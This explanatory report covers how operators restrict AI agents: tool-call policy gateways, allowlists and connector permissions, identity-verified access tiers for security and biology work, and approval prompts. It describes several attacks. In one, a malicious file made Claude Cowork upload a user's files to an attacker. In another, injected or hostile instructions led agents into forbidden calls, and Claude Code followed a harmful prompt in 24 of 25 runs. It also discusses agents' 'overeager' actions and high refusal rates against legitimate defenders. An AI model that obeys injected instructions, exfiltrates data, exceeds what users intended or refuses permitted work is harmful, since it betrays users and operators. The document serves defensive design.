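Requiring both policies to permit a call closes the gaps in the second and third rows. Neither policy helps with the last row, because the false claim is about a kettle that no tool can inspect.

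The choice between them depends partly on who would bear the loss. MiniScope's users connect their own mailboxes and calendars, and a person who tells an agent to delete their own email is not attacking anyone, so a policy can reasonably follow that user's wishes. A customer-service agent spends the shop's money and reads records about other people, so the customer's request can't be the only source of its permissions.

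Tests of these systems have mostly used only one kind of attacker.

| System | Who determines the policy | Attack success, without and with it | Effect on legitimate work | Attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala's gateway | Operator, by role | 48.5–68.5%, 0% | No wrongful denials; completion 12.1 points lower to 4.2 higher than with prompting | Hostile requests |
| Progent | A model, from the user's request | 39.9%, 1.0% | Completion held; wrongful denials not counted | Injected instructions |
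| MiniScope | User, by approving what the plan needs | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| SEAgent | Operator, by labels and rules | 39.1%, 0% | 0–5.1% wrongly blocked; 4.7 points fewer correct calls with memory on | Injected instructions |

SEAgent shows that a policy fixed by the operator does not automatically restrain users. Ji and colleagues include malicious users among their attackers, but their answer is to keep each user's history separate, and they did not test this. Separate histories keep a guest's words out of the homeowner's session but do not control whether the guest may open the door. SEAgent's rules can refer to agents, tools and databases, but not to users. If a customer asked the model to refund a stranger's order, none of the four tested rules would apply and the call would go through.

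Progent can combine an operator's rules with the policy derived from the request. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the operator's rules do. In the procedure they describe, however, the gateway applies the request-based policy whenever the operator's rules neither allow nor forbid a call. If an operator forgets to mention refunds, the policy derived from the customer's request therefore decides whether to allow them. In the AgentDojo test, the fixed rules allowed harmless reading but forbade nothing. An operator with hostile users needs explicit prohibitions, or a design like Millstone's, in which the data owner sets the maximum permissions and later policies can only reduce them.

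Among newer designs, *Sapien* (2026) writes a policy from the task prompt before the agent starts work, so it should be tested as a defence for trusted users. Shang and colleagues' guard is instead a model trained to enforce the operator's policy. On their benchmark, it reduced violations by 40 to 44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and rejected fewer harmless requests. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a model read the company's policy and the whole conversation before any call that changes a record. This lets it apply rules that are hard to express as conditions on a call's arguments, such as whether the customer really agreed to a fee. But the model also reads a hostile customer's messages, which may persuade it to allow the call.

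A suitable test for the customer-service agent would include a customer who tries to talk it into a forbidden call, as *TACT-Bench* (November 2026) does. Its simulated user has a hidden goal and talks to the agent over several turns without seeing the agent's tool definitions. Each task lists the tools the agent must not call. Every hostile task also has related requests that the policy permits, so an agent can't score well by refusing everyone. The shop would need to add hostile requests that misuse a permitted tool, as in Shang and colleagues' benchmark, and injected instructions that target an honest customer.

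### What an allowlist entry grants

Tool restrictions can also fail when a permitted item does more than the operator intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a sealed environment that can contact only approved internet addresses. One of them belongs to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude send other files to the attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the transfer because the destination was on the approved list.

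Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting capabilities than as filtering destinations. Approving an address for one purpose also approves every other function the agent can reach through it, which in this case included uploading files to any customer's account. The company now checks that requests to its service belong to the user's own session. It also noted that the widely used isolation software had worked, while the filter it built itself had failed. A tool gateway is usually custom software too, so an operator should test it as carefully as the agent.

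The shop could make the same mistake by approving its payment provider's address so that the agent can issue refunds. If the provider also offers payouts and changes to bank details at that address, the agent can make those too. The shop could grant narrower access by giving the agent a refund function that accepts an order number and an amount without exposing the provider's credentials.

Permissions for connected apps can be too broad in the same way. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues examined the official connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more access than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could only read email, but it requested permissions that also allowed changing and deleting it. Those permissions covered 50 functions, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector also offered only reading, but it included an optional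 permission to change and delete files. A user who approved either set of permissions granted all the access it covered, regardless of which functions the connector listed.

A tool on the allowlist can also gain new abilities after approval. A tool that runs on the operator's own machines stays the same until the operator updates it, but the owner of a hosted tool can change what it does at any time, and the allowlist would still show the same name and address.

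## Checking permission outside the conversation

A classifier whose only input is a claim of permission can't distinguish honest users from dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 users tell a model, "I have permission to test this server," and 900 of them are honest. If the classifier passes a share q of the messages, on average it passes 900q from honest users and 100q from dishonest ones. Raising or lowering q changes the pass rate equally for both groups. Asking for a more detailed claim doesn't help much, because dishonest users can invent the details, and attackers in the Talos logs often needed only a short sentence.

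The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation. It can check who the user is, check whether they control the system they want to act on, or ask an accountable human to approve the action. A passport can show that a tester is a real person, but not that a hospital hired them to attack its network. Proof that a tester controls one server doesn't show that they control the server next to it. An approval is useful only to the extent that the approver has the authority to give it and reviews the request carefully.

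### Verified access for security work

When Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic said it was blocking high-risk dual-use security work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, because legitimate and harmful versions of this work differ only in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The company expected to block it "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

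Anthropic introduced such controls in October, when *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for security professionals. The tiers replaced both a single-level programme for the Opus and Sonnet models and Project Glasswing, which had given organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants.

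| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main evidence | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Proof of identity, description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Also a professional record and staff background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
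| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier through a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A registry entry is far better evidence than a claim in a chat because the applicant doesn't control the registry.

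Fable's block is still in place, although controls for checking permission outside the conversation now exist. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, while its twin, Fable 5.2, keeps the safeguards. The verification programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but not Fable. Anthropic has in effect opened the restricted work to known users under a different product name. Independent bug bounty hunters have only partial access. They can get Defense Access, but the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit writing accepts only organisations.

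Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Verified users can also expect some mistaken blocks on work their tier allows.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research and security testing with specialised models. Individuals apply for Blue, and must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass identity verification and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification includes a government ID check.

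The tiers unlock different models as well as different tasks. With the Blue tier, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer security requests, but the stronger Astra keeps its standard safeguards. OpenAI relaxes Astra's safeguards only for organisations with the Red tier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model requires a further approval, and the front-end accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

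Verifying a company that sells security products does not automatically cover its customers. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each product or service. It accepts services in which the company's own staff use Claude and deliver finished work, and defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI barred all customer-facing use in its rules for GPT-5.5. Companies that buy Claude through another company must still pass Anthropic's checks. For example, a customer of Google's Agent Platform has to link its cloud project to a verified account and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

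### Verified access for biology

Approval for security work does not change Anthropic's biology safeguards, because a tester's accreditation is no evidence of competence or good intentions in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August 2026 that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development questions while the company and the US government set up separate access to Mythos-class models. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

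OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications only from organisations. It asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved organisations can use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biology, but must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model.

The terms also address the risk of a dishonest employee at an honest institution. They cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as regular access reviews, and a named employee who monitors use of the programme. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. These terms rely heavily on the institution to police itself, but its managers can find out what an employee is working on, which OpenAI may be unable to judge from the text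 of a conversation.

### Misuse and wrongful refusals

Neither company appears to have published how many verified users it has removed for misuse, or how many honest applicants it has turned away. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate the equivalent of a detector's recall or false-positive rate.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic considers it an undercount. It suggests that restricted access can produce a lot of defensive work, but an employee at a partner that reports thousands of flaws could still misuse the model.

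There is little public evidence of misuse. An unauthorised group reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch, according to a headline in the trade publication VKTR. The headline doesn't establish whether identity checks failed or the group found a way around them.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models, which wrongfully refuse legitimate users when they treat everyone as unverified. Verification introduces other errors. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and told the affected users to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. It does not say how many accounts were affected, and the fault may have admitted people who should have failed as well as inconveniencing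 people who should have passed. When OpenAI denies an application, its support staff can neither overturn the decision nor explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not learn what to correct.

### Proving control of the target

A verified tester can still attack a company that hasn't given permission. To check for permission, the front-end can generate a random code for the user to publish in the domain's settings or at a particular address on the server. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, rely on this kind of check. If the server belongs to a tester's client, the client can publish the code. A published code is harder to fake than a letter of permission.

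Proof of control is useful only if it limits what the agent can reach. After the user proves control of one server, the tool gateway should allow connections to that server and refuse others, enforcing this limit as it would any rule fixed by the operator. Otherwise a criminal could prove control of their own website and then attack someone else's. Even with this limit, the check shows only that the user controls the server, not that they have permission to test it. An intruder who has broken into a server may be able to publish the code there, and so may an employee whose manager never approved a test.

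The large programmes seem to rely more on promises than on this kind of proof. In-house and government teams that apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks commercial testing firms for credentials instead, although an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* limited client services to code and systems that the client owns or operates. OpenAI likewise allows work only on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. These rules give the companies grounds to remove someone who breaks them, but a dishonest user can still agree to them.

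### Giving users the result but not the model

An operator can reduce the need to verify users by limiting what they receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets an attacker steer the model. In Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, Mythos examines the customer's code in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask it to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch before it is applied.

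This design suits defenders who need only a fix, and it avoids asking each of them for a professional record. It doesn't suit a penetration tester whose job is to demonstrate the attack. The results can also help attackers, because people can sometimes build exploits from vulnerability reports or security patches, as Anthropic notes. Ownership of the code therefore still matters, since a criminal who scanned another company's software would get a list of places to attack. The person who approves the patches works for the customer, so their approval can keep a bad fix out of the code but can't protect outsiders from a dishonest customer.

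### Approval prompts and fatigue

An approval prompt requests a human's permission for one action rather than granting general trust to a person or project. Anthropic's Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

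The 93% figure is the share of all requests that users approved, not the share of harmful actions they let through, so on its own it can't show whether they judged well. Suppose an agent asks for 1,000 approvals and 20 of the actions are harmful. A perfectly attentive user would reject only those 20 and approve 98% of the requests. A careless user who rejected 70 at random would approve 93%, including about 19 of the 20 harmful actions.

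Other usage data are also ambiguous. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They may have stopped caring about individual steps or learned to watch for signs of trouble. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision becomes harder as agents write more complex commands and work in groups.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. This cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how well users judge the remaining requests. Those decisions should matter more because they concern actions outside the sandbox,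 where a tired user's approval can still let a command run.

Auto mode, a later addition, has software approve the safer actions. It catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, before they take effect, so about one in six gets through. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the software's mistakes were independent, the software would catch all ten only about 16% of the time. The 83% is a recall figure, so it doesn't count harmless actions that the software blocks. It also isn't a success rate against prompt injection or hostile users, since an agent that does exactly what a hostile user asks isn't being overeager.

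A permission prompt also has to appear before the action it covers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a project's files run code in Claude Code before the user had consented. In one, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

Even when a permission prompt appears in time, it only helps if the user understands what they are approving. A programmer can usually judge a command that deletes files, but an office worker using Claude Cowork often can't. For such users, Anthropic recommends that an administrator set a fixed boundary, with no exceptions that the user can approve.

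### Choosing who approves

Asking the user to approve an action protects an honest user from an agent's mistakes, but it is useless when the user is the abuser. If a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a stranger's order, asking the customer to confirm the refund adds no protection, so someone at the shop has to decide whether to allow it.

| Situation | Approval by the user | Approval by the operator or a second person |
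|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an honest request | Can catch it | Can catch it if the reviewer knows the user's aim |
| Hidden text in an email redirects a payment | Can catch it if the prompt shows the real recipient | Can catch it on the same condition |
| Someone tricks an employee into running a harmful prompt | Unlikely to help | Can catch it if the reviewer is shown which data would leave and where to |
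| A customer requests a stranger's refund | Useless | Can catch it by checking who placed the order |

The third row describes Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a harmful prompt and Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such messages. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the prompt's success rate would run from about 80% to almost 100%.

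This employee would have passed verification, because they were a real member of staff working on their own machine. An approval prompt would have gone to the same employee, who had just entered the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. Limits on files and network connections would have stopped this attack, and a second person can help by managing exceptions to those limits. For example, the front-end could block all new outside destinations until someone on the security team approves them.

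The reviewer should receive the actual recipient, amount and data from the tool gateway, because a summary written by the agent might repeat the attacker's false claims. The front-end should also prevent users from approving their own requests through a second account. Staff also get tired of prompts, so operators need to reserve this review for serious actions. If a shop handles 10,000 refunds a day and sends 2% to staff, two-minute reviews take nearly seven hours of staff time a day.

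### Costs to legitimate users

Professionals give up some privacy to get verified access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for a model without its filters. The claim about filters is exaggerated, since some safeguards remain, but Anthropic does monitor these users more closely, and the conversations it retains by default may list a client's unfixed security flaws. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control. That would help a firm protect its clients, but an individual would still have to hand over an identity document.

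Getting approval is harder for independent researchers, who may have the skill for offensive work but no organisation to apply through. Applicants' location and customers can also count against them. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could compel it to share access, and is more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours people who are already well known. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects more broadly that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

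The companies have responded partly with subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. This funding doesn't help defenders who can't qualify for access. A researcher without a company would benefit more from being able to qualify for offensive tools through published work, perhaps only for use on targets whose owners have confirmed the test.

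Whoever takes over a verified account inherits its permissions. To prevent such takeovers, OpenAI uses physical keys, which hold a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic requires Defense users to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that week would work for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier and require a login method that resists phishing. These measures make remote theft harder, but they don't stop a verified person from misusing the account or an intruder from taking over a computer that is already logged in.

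Stronger security can also lock out the rightful owner. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait on users who recover an account with a backup key. Users who lose every login method and recovery key may lose their account permanently.

Delays in approving access matter most during an attack. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow for a hospital with an intruder in its network, and high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past two weeks. While they wait, applicants for the higher tiers get access to any lower tier they qualify for. A hospital can avoid most of the problem by applying before an incident. Without approval, it can still use the public models to analyse logs and repair known flaws, though their classifiers may interrupt it when it tries to examine the malware.
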